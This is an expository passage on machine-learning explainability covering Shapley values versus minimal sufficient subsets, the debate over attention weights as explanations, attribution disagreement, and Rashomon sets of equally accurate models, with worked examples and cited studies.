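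This training also provides no information about a model already in use, because it produces a new model that may rely on different features. The new model also outputs only one subset per prediction. For "Tastes good, refreshing.", a penalty on length would push it towards {"Tastes", "good"} or {"Tastes", "refreshing"}, without favouring either. The reader will see only the subset the model learns to output, though the model may still be able to use the other.

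## Why do attribution maps for the same output disagree?

An attribution map covers every feature, unlike a single sufficient subset, but it gives each feature only one number, so it cannot show which features can replace each other. Different methods lose this information in different ways, which is one reason their maps disagree even when nobody has made a mistake.

### Three maps of an OR rule

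At the input (1, 1), either feature alone keeps the OR rule's output at 1. Suppose we hide a feature by setting it to a baseline value of 0, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ keep their values. Then $v(\varnothing) = 0$, while $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are all 1.

- *Removal* measures how far the output falls when one feature is hidden, which gives (0, 0).
- *Insertion* measures how far the output rises from the baseline when one feature is restored, which gives (1, 1).
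- *Shapley values* come from restoring the features one at a time in a random order and averaging the change that each one makes. Feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so it scores 1/2, and so does feature 2.

All three maps are correct. Removal tests whether the output depends on a feature when everything else is in place, and insertion tests what the feature can do alone. A Shapley value is the feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could arrive. For $n$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

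$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and the fraction is the chance that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before $i$.

Lloyd Shapley devised this formula in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) lists four properties that no other formula has in combination. The scores add up to the total change in output, a player that adds nothing to any group scores 0, interchangeable players score the same, and when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of its scores in the separate games. In the OR example, the total change is 1. The Shapley values add up to 1, while the removal scores add up to 0 and the insertion scores to 2. SHAP, a widely used tool that Scott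 Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values for a model's features.

The Shapley map has a cost, which shows when we put the OR rule beside two other models at (1, 1).

| Model | Removal | Insertion | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | {1} and {2} |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | {1, 2} |
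| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | {1, 2} |

The Shapley values are the same whether either feature is enough or both are needed. With two features, the removal and insertion maps together distinguish the two models, but with four features even both maps can fail to distinguish different models. For example, when every feature is 1, the model ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR ($x_3$ AND $x_4$) has the minimal sufficient subsets {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while ($x_1$ AND $x_3$) OR ($x_2$ AND $x_4$) has {1, 3} and {2, 4}. In both models, every feature scores 0 by removal, 0 by insertion and 1/4 by Shapley value. The two models differ only in how the features are numbered, and within each model all four features have the same role, so any method that ignores the numbering must give both models the same map.

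### When Shapley values and sufficient subsets are both right

Camburu and colleagues show the same conflict with a hand-written sentiment model. The model checks a review for three terms in order and returns the score of the first one it finds: 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice", and 0.6 for "good". If it finds none of them, it returns 0.

| Review | Output | Minimal sufficient subset | Shapley values |
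|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | {"nice"} | "nice" 0.4, "good" 0.3 |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | {"very", "good"} | "good" 0.417, "nice" 0.367, "very" 0.116 |

In the second review, the subset contains exactly the words that triggered the rule. The Shapley values give "nice", which the rule didn't use, about three times the score of "very". This is also correct, because the model falls back on "nice" when "good" is missing, while "very" has no effect without "good". Camburu and colleagues conclude that the model has two kinds of true feature-based explanation. The subset describes what mattered for the complete input, while the Shapley values average over versions of the input with words removed.

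The averaging in Shapley values sometimes helps. In the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing.", the second "amazing" passed the masking test as part of an explanation of the taste score. Its Shapley value is only 0.08, compared with 0.42 for the first "amazing", so the Shapley values are closer to what the model does with the full review.

But Shapley values can also introduce artefacts. A model that scores only what a review says about smell gives −0.3 to "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." The minimal subset is {"peculiar", "smell"}, which is what the model used. The Shapley values are −0.29 for "smell", 0.26 for "Tastes", −0.14 for "horrible" and −0.13 for "peculiar". The value for "Tastes" is so high because hiding the word makes "horrible" describe the smell, which would lower the model's score to −1. If the review says "amazing" instead of "horrible", the Shapley value for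 "Tastes" drops to 0.02, although the model ignores the taste in both reviews.

Shapley values also don't show that two words are alternatives. In "Tastes good, refreshing.", "Tastes" scores 0.4 and the other two words score 0.1 each. A model that added 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three words would have the same map, but it would reach 0.6 only with all three. Camburu and colleagues suggest giving users both kinds of explanation. For the first film review, the subset shows that "nice" is enough, and the map shows that "good" would have counted if "nice" had been absent.

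### Credit for features in no abductive explanation

Some researchers think the conflict is more than a difference of perspective. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argued that a feature found in no abductive explanation is irrelevant to the prediction, so a sound method should score it 0. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give a two-feature model for which Shapley values break this rule about as badly as possible. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$ and −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$.

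At (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output, so {1} is the only abductive explanation and feature 2 is irrelevant. In place of a single baseline, this version of SHAP sets $v(S)$ to the model's average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 1) on $S$. The averages are $v(\varnothing) = 3/4$, $v(\{1\}) = 1$, $v(\{2\}) = 5/4$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. The scores follow:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac54\right) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

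The feature that settles the output scores 0, and the irrelevant one gets all the credit.

The method also fails on models that weren't built to make it fail. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. Some irrelevant feature had a larger score in absolute value than some relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs in the meningitis tree and 82 of 486 in the fruit tree. In decision diagrams built from five public datasets, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

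Choosing a different baseline does not necessarily remove the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the problem became more common in their first experiments with baselines. In the two-feature model, a baseline of (0, 0) gives 1/2 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, so the irrelevant feature still gets the higher score.

The more serious reply is that Shapley values measure something other than relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this because they can't see what the scores could mean that wouldn't mislead someone making a decision. They also quote earlier researchers who promised that a feature with no influence would score 0. But one of their own examples suggests a meaning. For one patient in the meningitis tree, age and place of residence are together sufficient for an output of 1, and so are age and the absence of vomiting. The absence of petechiae (small red spots on the skin)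 is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.143, while residence and vomiting score 0.045 each. For another patient, the presence of petechiae is sufficient by itself for an output of 1. So learning that a patient has none lowers the expected output, and the negative score reflects this.

The guarantee of a zero score also holds formally, because it covers only features that never change $v$, and feature 2 in the toy model raises $v$ from 3/4 to 5/4 when it arrives first. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic of a complicated function, and that researchers must work out how it relates to the question people want answered. Here, a Shapley value based on averages is a reasonable statistic for how a feature shifts the expected output but a poor one for deciding which features fixed this output, and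 a user who reads it that way will sometimes be badly wrong.

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics keep Shapley's formula but change $v$, so that $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature model, this gives the scores they wanted, 1 and 0. But the corrected scores still don't show whether either feature is sufficient alone or both are needed: at (1, 1), the OR and AND rules both get (1/2, 1/2). The scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Any score that separates relevant from irrelevant features would have to solve the same problem.

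### The attention dispute

Researchers who study language had a similar argument in 2019, about whether a model's *attention weights* explain its output. The models in question read a text and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with the weights adding up to 1, and the output is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Bigl(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Bigr),$$

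where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The weights are easy to draw as a heat map over the words, and many researchers had taken the heaviest words to be the reason for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things they would expect if attention weights faithfully explained a model's output: the weights would agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights would give a different output. They used recurrent networks, which read text in sequence, on classification, question answering and inference tasks.

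Attention agreed weakly with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. Their average rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. For a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets.

For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed while changing the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output, which was often tiny. They then searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that moved the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Their distance measure runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that share no words, and for many texts the search came close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights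 highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible. The main exception was diabetes diagnosis from hospital notes, where changing the weights altered positive predictions, probably because a few words are decisive.

The formula helps explain this result. Suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 3, 1 and 2 for three words. Putting all the weight on the third word gives a weighted sum of 2, and so does splitting the weight evenly between the first two. A review of 179 words, the IMDb average, has 179 weights, but only their weighted sum has to stay the same, so many sets of weights give the same output.

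In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. Finding an alternative refutes only the claim that no other explanation exists. They also objected that the model's attention layer would never have produced the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, without showing that any one model could produce them all.

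So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained such a model. Their *adversary* learned to match the original model's outputs while keeping its attention as different as possible, with a setting $\lambda$ that controlled how hard it pushed for difference. They also ran three other checks:

1. They fixed all the weights to be equal, to see whether a task needed attention at all. Two news datasets barely did, so they dropped them.
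2. They retrained the original model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It varied little on short film reviews (SST), but a good deal on negative diabetes cases.
3. They gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, to see whether they helped it classify.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and have a maximum of 1.

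| Dataset | Original model | Equal weights | Adversary | Distance of adversary's attention | Simple network with original weights | Simple network with adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

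The adversaries show that one model can produce very different attention across a whole dataset without losing accuracy. But their attention weights were much less useful to the simple network on three of the four datasets. The last column comes from adversaries with a stronger push for difference, though the one for IMDb still scored 0.905 itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary training finds something meaningful in the words. They also conceded that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants one true account of how a model links its input to its output.

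The original model computes one set of attention weights for each text, and neither design shows that it computes a second. Jain and Wallace kept the model but gave it weights it never computes, while Wiegreffe and Pinter found weights that a different model computes. The simple network shows that the original weights carry information about the words, but not that the original model relied on those words.

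Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that the trained adversary searches too narrowly, because copying the original model's outputs, mistakes included, pushes it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reproduced the adversary on the IMDb, anemia and diabetes datasets, but the method failed to produce different attention for question answering and inference. So for two-way classification, attention does not give the only explanation, and whether it gives one of several depends on what the reader wants from it. Jain and Wallace allowed that several plausible explanations might exist, but they thought a model should then highlight all of them, which a single set of weights can't do. These experiments used small networks with one attention layer, so they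 don't settle the matter for current language models, which have many.

### Question, baseline or sampling noise

Researchers call conflicts between attribution maps for the same model and input the *disagreement problem*, a term coined by Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation was below 0.5 even between methods that many people treat as interchangeable. Several causes contribute to such low correlations, and only some of them reveal anything about the model.

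The maps often disagree because the methods measure different quantities. Camburu and colleagues cite the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). Integrated gradients, which adds up the function's slope along a straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input, gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is the smaller value along that line. Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature because raising either one alone from 0 leaves the minimum at 0.

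Létoffé and colleagues measured how much a change of question matters in practice. They ranked features with SHAP and with nuSHAP, which estimates their corrected scores, and gave both tools the same sampled inputs. Across 11 datasets, the average overlap between the top of the two rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0 on handwritten digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the datasets with the most overlap. Iris has only four features, though, so some of its overlap would occur by chance.

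Two methods can also use the same formula but differ in what they substitute for hidden features. For the OR rule at (1, 1), the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) with a baseline of (0, 0). They are (1/8, 1/8) if $v$ averages over all four inputs, and (0, 0) if the baseline is (0, 1), because the output is already 1 at that baseline. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in radar images, notes that maps from a single method can also shift when researchers change how they cover up parts of the image.

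When features are correlated, the map also depends on how the method fills in hidden features. *Interventional* SHAP draws them independently of the visible ones, while *conditional* SHAP draws them from cases that match the visible ones. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 in half of cases and 1 in the rest. At (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives (1/2, 0) and conditional SHAP gives (1/4, 1/4). The interventional map describes what the model computes, while the conditional map describes how informative each feature is about the output. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reports that people mainly use the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate. *GRANITE* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by correlation from disagreement caused by how methods divide the joint effects of several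 features. It also shows that correlation can change a feature's attribution even when the feature enters the model as a simple added term.

The remaining cause is *sampling noise*. Exact Shapley values need $v$ for every subset of features, and 30 features have over a billion subsets, so tools usually work from a sample. Suppose a tool draws random orders for the OR rule with baseline (0, 0). Each order gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which feature arrives first. After 100 orders, the typical error in each score is 0.05, and the chance of an exact tie is about 8%. Most runs therefore rank one feature above the other, and a second run may well reverse the ranking. With 10,000 orders the typical error falls to 0.005, and pairing every order with its reverse removes the error in this example.

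More sampling cannot remove the other causes of disagreement. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley values can violate a consistency requirement for redundant features, because these values depend on how the missing features are distributed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends three checks before researchers report that two methods disagree. They should first confirm that both methods explain the same output number and divide the input into the same features, then compare how the methods fill in hidden features, and then measure each method's error against a longer run. A difference counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks. The checks are sensible, but two methods can pass them and produce matching maps even when the output has more than one explanation. The two four-feature models have identical maps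 by removal, insertion and Shapley value, and each has two minimal sufficient subsets that none of the maps shows.

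## What do equally accurate models with different explanations show?

The attribution maps in the previous section disagreed about a single model. Explanations can also disagree because equally accurate models rely on different features.

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Breiman also measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the data points and recording how much the model's loss rose. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, combined the two ideas. They defined the Rashomon set formally as

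$$\mathcal R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in \mathcal F : \mathbb E\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb E\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is a class of models, $L(f,Z)$ is the loss of model $f$ on a random data point $Z$, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model (ideally the best in the class), and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Which models count as equally good therefore depends on the class, the loss and the tolerance, all of which the researcher chooses.

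### Two identical features

Suppose two features always have the same value, so $x_1 = x_2$, and the target is $y = x_1$. Consider the models

$$f_a(x) = a x_1 + (1-a) x_2, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

All of these models predict $y$ perfectly. The model with $a = 1$ uses only $x_1$, the model with $a = 0$ uses only $x_2$, and the others use both.

To measure how much a model relies on $x_1$, Fisher and colleagues replace $x_1$ with its value from another random data point, leave $x_2$ and $y$ alone, and compare the loss before and after. They mostly use the ratio of the two losses, which is undefined here because the original loss is zero, but they also allow the difference. If $x_1'$ is the replacement value, the prediction is off by $a(x_1' - x_1)$. With squared error, the average loss therefore rises from 0 to

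$$a^2\, \mathbb E (x_1' - x_1)^2 = 2a^2\, \mathrm{Var}(x_1).$$

The same calculation for $x_2$ gives $2(1-a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1)$. With a variance of 1, the results are as follows.

| $a$ | Reliance on $x_1$ | Reliance on $x_2$ | Reliance on the pair, replaced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the feature, and a developer can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class depends on it. Here the range is 0 to 2 for each feature, so some good models ignore the feature and others rely on it heavily. The upper limit also depends on the class. The model with $a = 2$ fits perfectly too, and its reliance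 on $x_1$ is 8, but we excluded it by keeping $a$ between 0 and 1.

Every good model relies on at least one of the two features, but the two ranges, taken separately, don't show this. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) therefore represents all of a model's reliance scores as one point. The *variable importance cloud* is the set of these points for every model in the Rashomon set. In our example it is a curve that runs from (0, 2) through (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 0), so a model can rely less on one feature only by relying more on the other. The last column of the table shows that the pair is equally important in every model, so the data determine how much the pair matters but not how much a model relies on each feature.

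Dong and Rudin apply this to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Dong and Rudin object that another model might fit the scores equally well without using race. They imagine a world in which people who have committed crimes before are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race or age, but young or black offenders are more likely to be convicted. A model might then predict reoffending well by relying mainly on race, age or criminal record. A researcher who fitted only one such model could easily mistake its main feature for the cause.

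### What changes when the data change

The Rashomon set is unstable when the data are resampled. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 *bootstrap* resamples (random draws with replacement) from an artificial dataset of 124 observations. The number of good models per resample ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the model class reliance for one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't rely on the feature. In another, it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

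Their *Rashomon Importance Distribution* (RID) averages over the resamples. For feature $j$ and importance level $k$,

$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb E_{D_b}\!\left[\frac{\text{number of good models for } D_b \text{ in which } j \text{ has importance at most } k}{\text{number of good models for } D_b}\right],$$

where $D_b$ is a random resample. Each resample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose one resample has 10 good models, 5 of which ignore the feature, and another has 10,000, none of which do. The shares are 50% and 0%, so RID at zero is 25%. Pooling all the models would give 0.05%.

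To test RID, Donnelly and colleagues generated 50 datasets from each of a set of known rules and measured how much the importance ranges overlapped between datasets. On the noisy datasets, the median overlap was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both model class reliance and the variable importance cloud. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends RID for this stability, noting that swapping a single observation can change an ordinary importance estimate.

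But averaging importance across good models can hide the fact that some of them do without a variable. Donnelly and colleagues used RID to find which genes predict a high level of HIV RNA in infected cells. The little-studied gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% chance of having importance above zero, which they describe as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. Yet in 96.2% of the resamples, the gene's model class reliance range included zero, which means that at least one good model could do without it. Most good models use the gene, but it is not necessary in the sense that every good model needs it. The cells also came from only two donors, and resampling cells cannot measure how much people differ.

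RID also depends on how we weight the models. In the two-feature example, the average reliance on $x_1$ is 2/3 if we weight all values of $a$ between 0 and 1 equally. It rises to 1 if we weight all values of $a^2$ equally instead, and the data give no reason to prefer either weighting.

### Keep what all good models share, or choose one

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) propose reporting only the statements about importance that hold in every good model. They illustrate this with five small neural networks trained on the same artificial data. The true rule treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ symmetrically, gives $x_3$ a smaller role and ignores $x_4$. All five networks were accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 on a target whose standard deviation was 4.91.

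At an input where all four features had the same value, $x_2$ had a higher SHAP score than $x_1$ in four of the networks and a lower one in the fifth. The average scores were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$, but they should be equal because the true rule is symmetric. The fifth network was the second most accurate, so Laberge and colleagues saw no reason to prefer the majority's ranking. They conclude only that $x_1$ and $x_2$ each matter more than $x_3$. They don't rank $x_1$ against $x_2$, and they drop $x_4$ because its effect is positive in some networks and negative in others.

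The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs of features unordered. It may order fewer pairs than an averaged ranking, but it never contradicts one. If one feature scores lower than another in every model, and neither feature's score changes sign between models, the first feature also scores lower on average.

For linear and additive models, Laberge and colleagues can check every good model without listing them. They can do this because the good models fill an ellipsoid around the best fit, and a formula gives the lowest and highest value of each score. The range between these values grows with the square root of the extra loss allowed, so allowing four times as much extra loss doubles the range. Allowing more loss can only remove statements that hold for every good model, and allowing enough removes them all.

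They applied this to the prices of 1,446 houses, with a tolerance equivalent to $200 of extra error. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, low build quality and a very small first floor lowered the predicted price the most in all the good models. The lack of a garage also lowered it in the best fit but raised it in some good models, so the explanation leaves it out. Good models can agree and still be wrong, as they were for a house that sold for $466,000, where their predictions ranged from $350,000 to $415,000.

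The consensus rule is of little use when features can replace each other. In the two-feature example, the score of $x_1$ is zero when $a = 0$ and nonzero otherwise, so its sign varies between models and the rule drops it. The rule drops $x_2$ for the same reason. The explanation is empty, although every good model uses at least one of the two features. Laberge and colleagues avoided much of this problem with the houses by first keeping only one feature from each highly correlated pair. In the two-feature example, a consensus about groups of features would be more useful, since every model in the table relies on the pair to the same extent.

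Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the papers on model class reliance, the cloud and RID, also sees the choice among good models as an opportunity. Dong and Rudin argue that if some good models don't rely on race or gender, developers should use one of those, since the loss of accuracy is negligible. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, add that having a choice makes it easier to get a model that is fair, robust or readable. The hope for a readable model has some theoretical support. Semenova and colleagues showed in 2022 that when many near-optimal models exist, some of them can be simple, as reported in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026).

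Haghighat and colleagues also describe a way to settle disagreements between models' predictions. They find the two good models whose predictions differ most on held-out data, check which one does worse where they differ, and correct it towards the true labels and the average prediction. After many corrections, they can train one readable model to copy the result. This procedure does not reconcile explanations. The models $f_a$ already make identical predictions whenever $x_1 = x_2$, so there is nothing to correct, even though they rely on different features.

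Which advice to follow depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to learn about house prices or HIV should prefer the consensus, because one model's explanation may reflect an arbitrary choice. Someone who has to deploy a model needs one model, and a simple one is easier to check. With the two identical features, that could be the rule "predict $x_2$", which anyone can understand. But it doesn't follow that $x_1$ is unrelated to the target, and the choice will matter if the features ever come apart. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the model $f_a$ predicts $a$, so the equally good models give every answer from 0 to 1. (A developer could also use this freedom to pick a model with a convenient explanation, a problem for a later section.)

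### Random seeds and driving scenes

Neural network training involves several random choices, and Apicella and colleagues tested which of them affect explanations. They trained networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets, and the convolutional network ResNet-20 on two image datasets. For each dataset and batch size, they trained four pools of 100 networks. They varied only the starting weights in the first pool, only the order of the training data in the second, only *dropout* (which switches off random units during training) in the third, and all three in the fourth. They kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best in their pool, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

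They then compared attribution maps from pairs of networks that gave an input the same label, measuring what fraction of the top features the two maps shared. On the tabular data, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top features, and changing the data order or dropout had less effect. The pattern was broadly the same for four attribution methods. Varying everything at once gave similar results to varying the starting weights alone, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine which features these networks rely on.

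The number of good models did not reliably indicate how much they differed. On the spoken-letter dataset ISOLET, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points when the starting weights varied and 0.9 when dropout varied (at a batch size of 32). Varying the starting weights therefore left fewer networks within a given tolerance of the best, but those networks differed more from one another.

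The networks' predictions differed too. For up to about 50% of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two good networks gave different labels. The figure was less than 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. An image counts even if only one of the 100 networks disagrees with the rest, so a low rate of disagreement per network can produce a high figure. If each network independently differed from the majority on 0.7% of images, about half of the images would count.

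On images, the source of randomness made less difference to the overlap between maps. Apicella and colleagues suggest two reasons. The more plausible is that convolutional networks tend to learn similar visual features, but they couldn't test this because they never ran the two architectures on the same data. The other is that accidental agreement is more likely on images, since the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values and the top 10% of a small table contains only a few. That can't explain a higher average overlap, because two random selections of 10% share a tenth of their members on average, however many values there are to choose from.

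Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement in *Rashomon in the Streets*, a study of driving scenes. Their models had to identify which object, such as a pedestrian or another car, had caused a vehicle's action. All 100 of the boosted-tree models they trained came within 5% of the best one's performance, as did 32 of the 116 graph neural networks. For each scene, they ranked the features by importance in every model and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when they are all identical.

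| Models | Number of good models | Average $W$ | Average $W$, correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Graph networks | 32 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For $m$ models, the average rank correlation between two of them is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$. It is 0.31 for the trees and 0.04 for the graph networks, so the networks' rankings are almost unrelated. Much of the disagreement among the trees concerns minor features. Their agreement on which features are most influential was between 0.6 and 0.9, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

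The last column needs caution because random rankings give an average $W$ of $1/m$, so $W$ rises when fewer models are compared. If only seven graph networks picked the right object in a scene, random rankings would give an average of 0.14. The apparent doubling may therefore not reflect better agreement, and by the measure based on top features, the networks agreed less when they were right. Spieker and colleagues suggest that ambiguous explanations are inherent in the problem. The type of model also seems to matter, given the large gap between the trees and the graph networks, although they also received somewhat different inputs.

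### Ranges from a sample of networks

Researchers can compute the whole Rashomon set for linear models and small decision trees. For neural networks they can only sample it, usually by training repeatedly. This makes the reported ranges of feature reliance too narrow, because the lowest and highest values in a sample can't fall outside the true range. A sample also overstates how much the models agree, since a statement that holds in 100 networks may fail in one that nobody trained.

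More training runs don't necessarily reveal the full range of reliance. Suppose we fit weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ to the two identical features by gradient descent. Because the features are identical, every step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Training ends when the weights add up to 1. If both start between −0.1 and 0.1, then $w_1$ ends between 0.4 and 0.6, and the reliance on $x_1$ is between 0.32 and 0.72. The true range is 0 to 2, but no number of restarts from this range of starting weights would produce a model that ignores either feature.

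Wiegreffe and Pinter's attention experiments show a similar gap in trained networks. Retraining barely changed the attention on short film reviews, but their adversarial model had a very different attention pattern and almost the same accuracy. Apicella and colleagues say that their own sets include only the models their training procedures can reach. Laberge and colleagues criticize earlier work that averaged explanations over retrained models for the same limitation.

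Averages are easier to estimate than extremes. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, studied the predictions of language models and other models, not explanations. They warn that two small groups of networks trained by the same procedure can give different answers to a borderline case, but this error shrinks as the groups grow.

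Small decision trees can be listed exhaustively, so importance rankings from a few trees can be checked against rankings from many. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared rankings based on the best 10,000 trees with rankings based on fewer. On a bank dataset, the rank correlation was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. On a diabetes dataset, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.89. A hundred trees can therefore give a reasonable overall ranking when a single tree gives a misleading one. But an exhaustive search found these 100 trees, whereas 100 training runs of a neural network are not guaranteed to find the best 100 models.

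### The data or the model

Even a complete Rashomon set shows only which models the data leave open, not what one fixed model computes. For example, $f_1$ fails if $x_1$ is corrupted, even though another model in the set, $f_0$, uses only $x_2$.

An output can have several explanations even when there is only one good model. Suppose the training data contain all four inputs to the OR rule, with the correct labels. Only the OR rule then has zero loss, so it is the only model in the Rashomon set when the tolerance is zero. Its output at (1, 1) still has two minimal sufficient subsets.

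| Question | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Must every accurate model of this kind rely on race? | the Rashomon set |
| Could a model without $x_1$ predict just as well? | the Rashomon set |
| Would the explanation survive retraining? | repeated runs of the same training procedure |
| Did the bank's model use age for this applicant? | that model |
| Would this output change if $x_1$ did? | that model |
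| Does this network have a spare route to its answer? | that model |

Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, whose workings are secret, by examining other models that predict its scores well. They computed the range of how much such models can rely on race and sex, and concluded that these features and their proxies are probably not the main factors in the COMPAS score. For the range to cover COMPAS itself, they had to assume that at least one of the good models relies on these features exactly as much as COMPAS does. This assumption is reasonable if the class of models is broad, but they couldn't check it without access to COMPAS.

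Spieker and colleagues suggest that their graph networks disagree because each contains many redundant pathways to its answer, but 32 networks with one pathway each could disagree just as much. To test for redundancy, a researcher would have to disable a pathway inside one network and see whether another takes over.

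## What happens inside a model when the component doing the work is removed?

Researchers first saw one part of a language model take over from another in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They gave GPT-2 small prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They called this task *indirect object identification* (IOI), and it has since become a standard test case.

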